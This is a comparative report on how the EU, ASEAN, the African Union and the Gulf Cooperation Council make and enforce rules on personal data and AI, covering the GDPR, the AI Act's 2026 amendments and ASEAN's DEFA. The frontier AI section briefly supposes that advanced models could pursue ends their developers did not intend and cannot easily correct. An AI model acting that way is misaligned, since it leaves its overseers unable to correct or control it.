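# Regional Blocs and AI Rules: Convergence, Fragmentation and the Prospects for Global Agreement

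## Regional blocs, and what it means for their rules to converge

A regional bloc is a standing organisation of states in one region that can adopt common rules or guidance for its members. Most blocs began with trade, diplomacy or security and took up personal data and artificial intelligence (AI) much later, mostly for practical reasons. Data and software cross borders easily, and a firm that sells one product in ten neighbouring countries has to learn ten sets of rules if each government writes its own.

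Four blocs have done enough of this work to be compared: the European Union (EU), the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the African Union (AU) and the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), whose members are Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. Together they have 99 members, about half of the world's states. Their legal tools differ widely. The EU has a binding AI law, ASEAN pairs voluntary AI guidance with a binding digital agreement, the AU relies on treaties, and the GCC works mainly through guidance.

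### Members, votes and binding force

The elected European Parliament and the Council, where a minister from each national government sits, make EU law together. About 80% of EU legislation passes the Council by qualified majority. The Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* states that a law needs votes in favour from at least 55% of member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against, and blocking a law takes at least four states. As many as twelve governments can therefore vote against a law and still have to obey it. According to the Council of the European Union's *Voting system*, each state keeps a veto in a limited number of sensitive areas, but data protection and AI are not among them.

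EU laws take two main forms, which are defined in Article 288 of the *Consolidated Version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex). A regulation is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every member state, so courts in Lisbon and Riga use the same text. A directive binds each state to a result but lets it choose the form and methods, and the state usually complies by passing a national law.

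ASEAN decides by consultation and consensus, under Article 20 of the *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations*. Where consensus fails, the Summit of heads of state or government may choose another way to decide. Article 21 permits an "ASEAN Minus X" formula, which lets some members go ahead while others wait, but only in carrying out economic commitments and only if there is a consensus to use it. Members also promise not to interfere in one another's internal affairs, and Article 5 leaves them to pass the domestic legislation their obligations require. A serious breach of the charter goes to the Summit, where the state in breach has a seat. The original charter lists ten members, and ASEAN's January 2026 reprint lists eleven because Timor-Leste has since joined.

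On paper, the AU's power to bind its 55 members is closer to the EU's than to ASEAN's. Its Assembly of heads of state and government decides by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds of the members eligible to vote, which is 37 if all are eligible. An older version of the African Union's *Rules of Procedure of the Assembly and the Executive Council* let the Assembly issue regulations and directives that bound members and became enforceable thirty days after publication, as well as non-binding declarations and recommendations. A state that ignored the Union's decisions without good reason risked sanctions, up to the loss of transport and communication links with other members. The Assembly revised its rules in 2021, as the African Union's *Decision on the Draft Rules of Procedures of the Assembly* records. For data protection, however, the AU chose a treaty, which binds only the states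 that formally commit to it by ratifying it, usually some time after signing.

The GCC is the smallest of the four. Its highest body, the Supreme Council, consists of the six heads of state, whom the Middle East Institute's *Gulf Cooperation Council Backgrounder* (2026) calls the Gulf's reigning monarchs. The GCC's 1981 charter requires unanimity for substantive decisions and a majority for procedural ones. The unanimity rule covers only members who attend and vote, and four of the six make a quorum, so a government with doubts can stay out of a vote and let a measure pass. The charter's stated aim is for members to formulate "similar regulations" in fields such as trade, health and legislation, but no clause makes a Council decision law inside a member state.

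| Bloc | Members | Who decides | Vote needed | Binding without national action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 27 | Council of ministers with the European Parliament | In the Council, usually 55% of states with 65% of population | Regulations yes; directives bind as to the result |
| ASEAN | 11 | Summit of leaders | Consensus | No |
| AU | 55 | Assembly of leaders | Consensus, or else two-thirds | Regulations yes, on paper; treaties only after ratification |
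| GCC | 6 | Supreme Council of monarchs | Unanimity of those voting | No clause provides for it |

A government's options for avoiding a common rule it dislikes therefore depend on the bloc. In the EU, it has to find allies before the vote, because a rule that passes applies to every member. In ASEAN or the GCC, it can object at the start, or agree and then delay the national law. An AU member that loses the argument over a treaty's wording can decline to ratify it.

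### Harmonisation, convergence and their neighbours

Harmonisation means deliberately making members' rules the same or nearly the same. Convergence means rules becoming more alike over time, whether or not anyone planned it. A bloc can work hard at harmonisation and get little convergence if members agree to a common text but then rewrite it at home or never implement it. Rules can also converge without a common lawmaker. The country profile in the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime policies/strategies* describes the data protection act of Lesotho, in southern Africa, as an attempt to meet EU standards, though no EU institution had the power to require that.

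Interoperability is a more modest goal. Rules are interoperable when they differ but a firm or regulator can use compliance with one as evidence of compliance with another. Suppose one country makes developers test hiring software for bias and file the results, while its neighbour requires a general risk assessment on its own form. If the neighbour's regulator accepts the bias tests as part of that assessment, the two rules interoperate without either legislature having to change them.

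Mutual recognition requires a formal agreement in which jurisdictions accept each other's approvals or test results as their own. The EU and the United States do this for inspections of medicine factories, though each keeps its own medicines law. Each regulator must trust the other's inspectors to have done the work, so similar statutes are neither required for recognition nor enough to secure it.

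All of these are meant to avoid fragmentation, in which rules differ so much that complying with one does not help a firm comply with another, or conflicts with it. Rules can differ without causing fragmentation. If two countries set different deadlines for reporting a data breach, a firm has little trouble because it can meet the shorter one in both. But it is in real difficulty if one country forbids it to send certain records abroad and another demands copies of them. Identical laws can also be expensive to comply with. If eleven countries each passed the same law requiring personal data to stay within their own borders, a company operating in all of them would need storage in each.

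Some researchers think the emphasis on matching rules is a mistake. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) presents a Cambridge study, led by Aleksei Turobov, of 327 official policy documents and press releases from ASEAN, the AU, the G20 and APEC (a forum of Pacific Rim economies). The study's central idea is "functional equivalence", meaning that different tools can produce similar outcomes. Countries in the Asia-Pacific use regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products, while the AU pursues datasets that represent its populations better, and on Turobov's account both are routes to fair AI. If that is right, governments could provide comparable protection without comparable statutes, and demanding uniform law would be wasted effort. But policy documents and press releases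 are evidence of what officials intended, so showing that a sandbox and a dataset programme protect people equally well would require measuring their effects.

### Text, legal force and enforcement

Rules can converge in their text, their legal force and their enforcement, and agreement at one of these levels does not guarantee agreement at the next. The text is the wording of a statute or guideline. Legal force is whether that text binds anyone, and whom. Guidance, declarations and principles that carry no legal penalty are called soft law. A soft-law guideline can share whole paragraphs with a statute, but a firm that ignores the guideline breaks no law. Enforcement depends on an authority having the staff, money and powers to make people comply, and on its using them.

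Lesotho and nearby Eswatini, both AU members, show how much these levels can differ. The Parliament of Lesotho's *Data Protection Act, 2012* (2012) exempts household use, information that nobody can trace to a person, national security and journalism. It lists the grounds on which an organisation may process personal information, including explicit consent, a contract and a legal duty. The information must be adequate, relevant and not excessive for its purpose, and any later use must fit that purpose. The organisation must normally collect it from the person concerned. Eswatini's 2022 Data Protection Act contains nearly the same exemptions, grounds and limits.

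The resemblance probably comes from a shared source. MISA, a media-freedom organisation in southern Africa, traces most data protection laws in the region to a model law produced by a project of the Southern African Development Community (a smaller grouping within Africa), the EU and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency. The model law didn't bind any government, but it still seems to have worked fairly well at harmonising the text of national laws.

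The two acts also have the same legal force, since both are statutes in operation. Lesotho's act took effect when it was published in the official gazette, and the duties it places on organisations do not depend on a regulator being appointed. *Data Protection Compliance in Lesotho* (2025), by the law firm Mayet & Associates, reports that many businesses there assume the act does not apply to them without a regulator. The firm sells compliance advice, so it has an interest in correcting that assumption, but the act supports its reading.

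The two countries differ in enforcement. Lesotho's act called for a new Data Protection Commission, with a legally trained chairperson and five members expert in fields such as statistics and finance, all appointed by the prime minister after a public call for candidates. In August 2025, thirteen years after the act, Mayet & Associates wrote that the commission still had no members. The ministry's chief legal officer, 'Makamohelo Mofilikoane, confirmed in the Lesotho News Agency's *Urgent gaps in cyber security data protection outlined* that it "has not yet been established". Much of the act depends on the commission. People who object to the use of their data must object to the commission, and a company that suffers a breach must notify it. Eswatini gave the same work to its telecoms regulator, the Eswatini Communications Commission, which already had offices and staff. That choice may explain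 much of the difference, though a comparison of two small states cannot prove it.

The two statutes look harmonised on paper, but a company with customers in both countries answers to a regulator in only one. Claims that AI rules are converging should be checked for the same gap, because most comparisons are based on the text, which is the easiest level to observe.

### Frontier AI and the global question

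Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike a system built for one job, such as reading X-rays, a general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and plan an experiment. A model at the frontier one year may be unremarkable the next, which makes it difficult to write a fixed definition into law. The safety concerns also differ greatly from those about a biased hiring tool. Frontier models could help people to mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or could pursue ends their developers did not intend and cannot easily correct. Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are.

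One reason for governments to agree on AI rules is that the harm can cross borders. A company can serve a model to users anywhere, and once somebody publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, no government can recall them. Another reason is competition. Governments may fear that imposing costly tests or delays on their own developers would let foreign rivals overtake them, so each may hold back from regulating even where all would accept a common rule.

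Yet very few states host these developers. The companies with the strongest models are American and their closest competitors are Chinese, and neither the United States nor China belongs to any of the four blocs. Arguably, the two countries could settle most of the matter between themselves, and a treaty with a hundred more signatures would mainly add delay. But many of the users live in other states, where some of the harm would also fall, and those states can set conditions for access to their markets.

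Some commentators have lost patience with global talks and look to regional blocs instead. Writing in Diplomatic Courier in April 2026, Louisa Tomar of the Center for International Private Enterprise argued that global AI governance had "largely stalled" at voluntary principles, and that bodies such as ASEAN seemed better placed to build trust and lower the cost of compliance. Tomar's concern is competitiveness in emerging economies. It is much less clear whether the argument applies to frontier safety, where a gap in one country's rules may affect every country.

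The remaining questions are whether the blocs' rules on data and AI converge, both within each bloc and between blocs, and whether regional convergence helps or hinders a global agreement on frontier AI. Data protection and trade offer decades of experience to draw on, but binding rules for frontier AI are only a few years old, so much of any answer about them has to be inference.

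## How the European Union makes one law for all its members

The EU makes one law for 27 countries by adopting a regulation, which applies in each of them without national legislation. Agreeing the text usually takes years, and national authorities do most of the enforcement. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has worked this way since May 2018. The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, has much the same design but gives part of the enforcement to EU institutions.

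### From proposal to binding text

In most fields only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. The Parliament and the Council each work out a position on the proposal. Their negotiators then meet the Commission in closed talks, known as trilogues, to settle a single text. The Parliament and the Council must both approve the same wording, so either can block the law.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act and is better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, went through these steps in eight months. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, reports that the Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026. The Parliament adopted its own on 26 March, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light*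 (2026) reports that the two responsible committees backed the deal by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions. The full Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

The AI Act and its amendment both rest on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which allows measures to improve the single market. For that reason, a company that complies with the Act can sell its system in every member state, and a government generally cannot add its own requirements unless the Act permits them.

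### From the 1995 directive to the GDPR

The EU first tried to harmonise data protection with Directive 95/46/EC, adopted in 1995, which gave member states three years to write its principles into national law. In January 2000 the Commission announced it was taking five of the fifteen members to court for failing to do so. The laws that did pass differed. The maximum fine was £500,000 in the United Kingdom, then a member, and normally €300,000 in Germany. A company active in several countries had to follow a separate law in each, and often deal with a separate regulator too.

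According to its preamble, the GDPR repealed the directive because the directive had not prevented fragmentation. The GDPR replaced the national statutes with one text, which allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Even so, the regulation leaves some choices to governments. Each state may set the age, from 13 to 16, at which children can consent to an online service's use of their data. Belgium chose 13 and Germany 16, so a games company still has to know which country a child lives in. States can also write their own rules on employees' data and on journalism. Governments probably would not have accepted the regulation without some of this freedom, but it means the law is not quite the same in every member state.

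National courts could still interpret the same law differently, and the Court of Justice in Luxembourg is there to prevent that. A national court that is unsure what an EU law means can ask the Court, and a court of last resort normally must. After the Austrian postal service used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings, Austria's supreme court asked whether someone claiming compensation under the GDPR had to show harm above some threshold of seriousness. In May 2023 the Court of Justice answered that a breach alone is not enough, but that the harm need not reach any such threshold. That answer binds courts in all 27 member states. The Commission can also sue a government that fails to carry out EU law, and the Court can impose fines if the government ignores its judgment. Both routes take years and depend on somebody bringing a case.

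### Who enforces the GDPR

National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. A company that operates across borders deals mainly with the lead authority, which is the one in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. This arrangement, called the one-stop shop, spares the company up to 27 parallel investigations. It also concentrates work on the Irish authority, because Meta, Google, Apple and several other large technology firms have their European headquarters in Ireland.

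The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot settle an objection, it goes to the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities can overrule the lead authority by vote.

Some of the disagreements have been large. In a case about how WhatsApp informed its users, Ireland's Data Protection Commission proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight authorities objected, the Board told Ireland to reassess, and the final fine in September 2021 was €225 million. In July 2022 the Irish authority proposed to stop Meta's transfers of Facebook data to the United States without fining the company. The Board insisted on a fine, which came to €1.2 billion in May 2023. The Irish authority also sued the Board, arguing that the Board had no power to order new investigations into Meta's services,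 but lost in January 2025.

The authorities in these cases all applied the same articles but disagreed about how serious the breaches were and how far to investigate. A common text does little to settle such disagreements. The Board narrows them, but only after a lead authority has finished its draft, which can take years. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, points to new procedural rules for cross-border cases that, from 2027, normally limit investigations to 15 months, with up to a year more for complex ones.

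### The AI Act's risk tiers and the missing standards

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. High-risk systems are legal but subject to the heaviest duties, including risk management, human oversight and record-keeping. They include stand-alone systems used in sensitive fields, for instance to rank job applicants or assess asylum claims, and safety components of products such as medical devices. Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties. For example, chatbot providers must ensure that users know they are not talking to a person. Most other systems, such as spam filters, face almost no new duties. General-purpose models have separate rules, which the Commission alone enforces.

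The Act's duties for high-risk systems are broad. For example, a system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act does not give a number. The detail is meant to come from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows a standard listed in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty. It may prove compliance in another way, but then it has to work out for itself what a regulator will accept.

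The Commission asked for the AI standards by the end of April 2025, but the standards bodies missed the date. Companies therefore faced binding duties from August 2026 without the documents that were supposed to explain how to meet them. Small firms probably suffer most, since they are the least able to pay for their own interpretation of the law. The missing standards were among the main complaints when the Commission consulted companies and public authorities later in 2025 on simplifying the law.

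### Late national authorities

Each member state also had to name at least two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on sale and can impose fines. A notifying authority approves the independent bodies that test certain systems before sale. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Marcelin writes that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 states.

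The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that maintains a public guide to the Act, made a fuller count on 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. Nine states had designated both kinds of authority. Twelve had only a draft law, an announcement or one authority in place, and six had designated none: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece. Of the five most populous members, only Italy had designated both. Germany's bill had not yet passed parliament, and Poland's had passed only the lower house.

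All 27 governments have listed their bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen and equality agencies, which the Act entitles to see documents on high-risk systems. The most likely reason they did better here than in naming market surveillance authorities is that the rights bodies already existed and governments only had to list them, whereas a market surveillance authority may need a new law, a budget and specialist staff.

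Governments have also organised the work differently. Cyprus gave every role to its communications commissioner, while Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies. In *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, Cabas Arráiz (2026) mapped 72 bodies across the 27 member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and found that 67% of these countries spread powers across existing regulators. The mapping seems to include plans as well as legal appointments, since it lists a central authority for Austria and Belgium, though neither had formally appointed one as of June. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, gives a far higher number and states that every government complied with the duty to notify. Its total probably includes the many local and sectoral offices that already police product safety. Even if every government has sent in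 a list, that is weak evidence that the listed offices are ready to inspect an AI system.

Dividing the work among sector regulators has an advantage, because a medicines agency knows more about diagnostic software than a telecoms regulator does. But a company selling the same hiring tool in ten countries may face ten authorities with different expertise and budgets, and the AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's one-stop shop for most systems. The Act's European AI Board, with one representative per member state, mainly advises and coordinates.

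### The 2026 amendments

The Digital Omnibus on AI was largely a response to these delays, and it mainly postponed deadlines. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk systems embedded in products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

The Commission had proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, and no later than the same 2027 and 2028 dates. The Parliament and the Council both rejected this in favour of fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an account of the negotiations by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Companies therefore know when the duties will start, but have no assurance that the standards will be ready first.

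The amendments also changed which authorities supervise which AI systems. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, already enforced the rules on general-purpose models. It now has exclusive power to supervise most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. National authorities remain responsible for systems built on another company's model, and for cases in policing, border control and finance. The AI Office therefore supervises a chatbot from a company that trained its own model, while a national authority supervises a recruitment tool that a small firm builds on another company's model. This removes much of the risk of uneven national enforcement for the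 largest developers, provided the AI Office has enough staff. The amending law's preamble calls for the Commission to provide them, but the funding depends on the EU's budget process.

The Council and the Parliament lightened some rules but also added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. These bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

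#### Reasons and objections

In the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council of the EU justify the delay on the grounds that late standards and late national arrangements made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The Commission estimated that its proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would come from ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. The final law kept a weaker duty to support staff in learning about AI, with no set level to reach, so the real saving is likely to be smaller.

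Industry groups mostly welcomed the plan, and some wanted it to go further. Niestadt reports that the telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA asked for the high-risk duties to apply only once the standards had been in place for a year. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, preferred fixed dates and named the two now in the law. SME United, which represents smaller businesses, wanted the dates tied to the standards instead.

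Consumer and civil rights groups objected to the delay and to how the Commission had prepared the proposal. The Commission had done no separate impact assessment, saying the changes were technical. The consumer organisation BEUC replied that they went well beyond targeted changes. Critics also opposed a plan to no longer require companies to register systems they had judged not to be high-risk, because outsiders would then have no easy way to find and question those judgments. The EU's data protection authorities shared that concern, and wanted strict limits on the use of sensitive personal data to look for bias.

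The lawmakers accepted several of these points. The final text keeps registration in a simpler form, and allows sensitive data for bias detection only where strictly necessary. They kept the delay, however, and its effects may outlast the new dates. A system lawfully on the market before the high-risk duties start to apply to it is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring tool launched in mid-2027 could therefore stay exempt for years. The critics have a strong case here, but their preferred alternative, keeping the August 2026 date, was also poor. It would have applied the duties in countries where no authority existed to enforce them, which tends to penalise the firms that comply voluntarily.

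### The stalled proposal on the GDPR

On the same day in November 2025, the Commission proposed a separate law to amend the GDPR and other data rules. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the plan would narrow the definition of personal data. Pseudonymised records, in which a code replaces a name, would no longer count as personal data for a company that has no means of re-identifying the people in them. Subject to conditions, companies could also rely on their "legitimate interest" to train AI models on personal data without asking for consent.

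The Council took until 21 October 2026 to agree its position. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that governments refused to change the definition, as the data protection authorities had urged, but supported allowing some use of sensitive data in AI development, with added safeguards. The privacy group noyb criticized that position in *AI* (2026) for creating "massive loopholes for AI". The Council's position is still only a negotiating mandate, and the GDPR has not changed.

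Trilogues cannot start until the Parliament has a position too. Two committees share the file, and their draft report left some issues open because the political groups disagreed, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break*. In early December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the Parliament had paused its talks because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was split. The federation is lobbying for stronger simplification, so it has a stake in how the delay looks, but the Parliament is still some way from a deal.

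### How slow is binding law?

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Main duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection directive | 1990 | 1995 | National laws due in 1998 |
| GDPR | January 2012 | April 2016 | May 2018 |
| AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | In stages, February 2025 to August 2028 |
| AI Act amendments | November 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 onwards |
| GDPR amendments | November 2025 | Not yet | Not yet |

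The GDPR took more than six years from proposal to application, and the last of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply more than seven years after the Commission proposed them. That is a long time for rules on a fast-moving technology. The 2021 proposal had no dedicated rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations, as ChatGPT became widely known.

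Most of the delay in EU lawmaking comes from having to find a majority in the Parliament and another among governments. A directive requires both as well, so choosing a regulation instead does not seem to be what makes the EU slow. The 1995 directive took about five years to negotiate, slightly longer than the GDPR, and then needed national laws that several governments failed to pass on time. Guidance can be slow too. Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel, whom Niestadt cites, complains that the process of writing guidelines to interpret the AI Act takes too long and favours established companies.

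The EU can correct a law quickly when its institutions broadly agree and a deadline is close. The AI amendments entered into force six days before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. But that was too late for companies that had already paid to be ready by August 2026, while companies that had done nothing to prepare lost nothing by waiting. Others may conclude that they should wait too. When the institutions disagree, as over the GDPR, a year can pass without the Parliament even agreeing on its own position.

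On balance, binding law works well for the EU as a way to set a common text, since no government can quietly decline to adopt it. It works much less well where the law depends on standards that others have yet to write, and the fixed dates in the 2026 amendments do not remove that dependence. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, the duties will apply without them unless the Commission, the Parliament and the Council go through the whole legislative procedure again.

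## How ASEAN combines voluntary AI guidance with a binding digital agreement

ASEAN has no common AI law. Its AI guidance is voluntary for companies and governments, and its binding digital commitments come from trade agreements. The newest, the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), covers AI among many other subjects. Ministers signed it in Manila on 14 November 2026.

### Why guidance comes first

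Because ASEAN decides by consensus, any one government can block a binding AI agreement, and the members differ widely in what they could carry out. Singapore's income per person is more than fifty times Myanmar's. Singapore publishes its own software for testing AI systems, while Cambodia and Myanmar still had no general data protection law in 2025. Cambodia's ministries probably couldn't administer a treaty strict enough to change anything in Singapore. Guidance avoids the problem because no parliament has to pass a law and no government is in breach if its companies don't follow it.

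ASEAN members' promise not to interfere in one another's affairs is also a reason to prefer voluntary guidance. Common rules on police use of facial recognition, for example, would have members judging how other governments treat their own citizens. Advice to a bank on testing its loan software is much less sensitive.

ASEAN had already taken a voluntary approach to personal data. Its 2016 framework on data protection set out principles such as consent and security, but expressly created no legal obligations. In 2021, ASEAN added model contractual clauses, which are optional for companies.

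### The two guides and the roadmap

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. The guide is meant for organisations that develop or use conventional AI, such as systems that score or predict, for commercial purposes. It does not cover military uses. Its seven principles are transparency, fairness, security, robustness, human-centricity, privacy and accountability.

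Under the guidance's practical advice, a bank that wants AI to handle loan applications would first make named staff or a committee responsible for the system. It would then use a template to help estimate how likely the system is to harm applicants, and how badly. That estimate determines whether a person should approve each decision, supervise and step in when needed, or leave the system to run alone. The bank would also check its training data, monitor the system in use, and tell customers that AI is involved.

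ASEAN's voluntary AI guide does not provide for certificates, inspections or penalties, and companies do not have to report that they use it. Its main follow-up is a regional working group of officials.

In January 2025, ASEAN followed with an expanded guide for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. It describes risks such as confident false answers, deepfakes, copyright infringement and leaks of confidential information. Much of its advice is for governments and covers nine areas, including incident reporting, independent testing and ways to show where content came from.

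Both guides draw heavily on Singapore's work. The 2024 guide has the same four-part structure as Singapore's model framework of 2020, and the nine areas in the 2025 guide match those in Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI. ASEAN has therefore achieved some textual convergence, largely by adopting its richest member's approach. That probably made drafting quicker, but a small firm in Laos may struggle to use advice written with Singaporean companies in mind.

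The Responsible AI Roadmap, which is also voluntary and from 2025, sets out steps that governments can take by 2030, allowing for their different starting points. Later that year, ASEAN's leaders agreed to set up an AI Safety Network for cooperation between members.

### How DEFA came about

ASEAN's leaders endorsed work on a binding digital agreement in the *2023 Leaders’ Statement on the Development of the DEFA* (ASEAN, 2023), adopted in Jakarta on 5 September. The negotiating framework that ASEAN (2023) published that month treated AI as a matter for regulatory cooperation. Governments therefore planned from the start to cooperate on AI while making firmer rules for trade.

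After 14 rounds of talks, ASEAN (2025) announced the "substantial conclusion" of negotiations on its digital agreement on 24 October 2025. But in March 2026 BusinessWorld reported that delegates were still negotiating several articles, citing Marie Sherylyn Aquia, a Philippine trade official. On 7 May ministers told their senior officials to settle the remaining issues, and the officials did so at a meeting in Manila on 27–29 May, according to ASEAN (2026).

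DEFA took about three years and two months from the start of talks to signature. The EU took almost exactly as long to move the AI Act from proposal to adoption. ASEAN's consensus process was no slower than the EU's majority voting in this case, although the AI Act contains far more detailed duties on AI.

#### When it will bind

*ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) describes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) as ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. Singapore's trade ministry said DEFA would enter into force on 13 May 2027, 180 days after signing, and replace ASEAN's 2019 agreement on electronic commerce. *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026) also gives the 180-day interval.

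DEFA may take effect on that day for some members and later for others whose legislatures are slow. Aquia said in March that each country would have to approve the text domestically, and that the Philippines would have to ratify it. JETRO (2025), Japan's trade promotion agency, had expected the agreement to take effect 12 to 18 months after signature. ASEAN's 2019 agreement took nearly three years, from its signing in January 2019 to December 2021.

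### What the agreement is likely to require

ASEAN negotiated DEFA without publishing drafts. In October 2025, the Foundation for Media Alternatives, a Philippine digital rights group, called for the contents to be disclosed to people in the region in *ASEAN civil society urges transparency and public engagement*. Liang's *Civil society groups question ASEAN’s digital economy pact* (2026) reports that campaigners were still asking for the text in September 2026, almost four months after the talks ended. Labour groups criticised the lack of transparency again the day after the signing, according to the Daily Tribune's *DEFA* news page. Most public accounts of the contents come from officials' summaries or from trade bodies writing before the signing. These accounts are reliable on the subjects DEFA covers but not on its exceptions, which will largely determine how much the agreement restrains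 governments.

#### Data flows

The baseline is the 2019 agreement, in which ASEAN members agreed to work towards removing barriers to data crossing their borders and not to require companies from other member states to keep their servers locally. But both promises were subject to each country's own laws, so a government could pass a law requiring local storage without breaking either.

DEFA may go further. In *ASEAN concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)*, published in June 2026, the British technology trade association techUK expected the agreement to ban only "unnecessary" requirements to store data locally. The effect of such a ban depends on who decides what is necessary, and ASEAN countries have already signed trade agreements with opposite rules on this.

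- Under the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which links ASEAN countries with China, Japan and three other economies, each government decides for itself whether its restriction is necessary. The others cannot take the matter to dispute settlement.
- Under the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which has four ASEAN members, a restriction must go no further than its purpose requires, and another government can generally challenge it.

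In 2022, Vietnam ordered domestic companies to store certain user data inside the country, partly on national security grounds. The first approach would leave such a rule in place, while the second would at least require Vietnam to defend it. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told Cepeda that data arrangements under DEFA would be subject to safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security. A government could justify most localisation rules on one of these grounds.

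#### Personal data and source code

techUK also expected members to recognise one another's data protection regimes. A Thai company could then send customer records to Malaysia on the strength of Malaysian law, without a separate legal check. Recognition of this kind requires each side to have a law worth recognising and an authority that enforces it, which would exclude some members for now.

Source code, the human-readable instructions of a program, gets less attention but may matter more for AI. To prevent forced technology transfer, trade agreements increasingly forbid governments from demanding a foreign company's code as a condition of selling its software. The Foundation for Media Alternatives fears that such a rule in DEFA would keep regulators from auditing code and algorithms for discrimination in sectors such as finance. Some agreements, such as the one between the United Kingdom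 and Singapore, let a regulator demand code for a specific investigation. A similar exception in DEFA would largely address this concern. If DEFA lacks one, a binding trade rule could limit what national AI laws in the region can require, even though DEFA's own provisions on AI are weak.

#### AI and disputes

In November 2025, before the text was final, JETRO described DEFA's AI provisions as cooperation without binding obligations. That description is consistent with the 2023 plan and with what governments have accepted elsewhere. The OECD's *Deepening and broadening digital trade integration from DEFA to the WTO* scores trade agreements on 28 digital subjects, giving one point for a binding commitment and half a point for a non-binding one. The CPTPP gets one point for data flows and none for AI. The UK–Singapore agreement, which the OECD calls the most ambitious in the world, gets half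 a point for AI. A binding AI article in DEFA would have gone further than either agreement.

Enforcement between governments is likely to be soft as well. In *What ASEAN’s New Digital Architecture Means for Canada*, the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, a think tank, expects DEFA to rely more on coordination between regulators, training and phased implementation than on formal dispute settlement. ASEAN has had a formal procedure for economic disputes since 2004, but no member is known to have taken a case through it to a ruling. A company harmed by a breach of DEFA will probably have to persuade its own government to raise the matter quietly.

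### Ready members first

DEFA lets countries that are ready go ahead with a particular project while others join later. Gan told Cepeda that this would allow ASEAN to move faster than its slowest member, and gave the example of a few countries opening data flows in one sector. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada links the arrangement to the "ASEAN Minus X" formula in ASEAN's charter, and says it gives slower members more time to take on the same obligations. On that description, all members should eventually follow the same rules, but there is a risk that the slower ones will never adopt them.

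Cross-border payments are the best available test. Rafitrandi and Setiawan (2026), in *The Two-Trillion-Dollar Question*, a commentary for the Indonesian think tank CSIS, describe how central banks agreed on a common policy framework in 2019 and then connected their systems in pairs, so that travellers could pay abroad by scanning a QR code. Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand signed a joint initiative in 2022, and Vietnam, Brunei and Laos joined within about two years. Rafitrandi and Setiawan think a network covering all of ASEAN is within reach. The sums are still small, with cross-border QR payments across Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand totalling only about $105 million by mid-2025.

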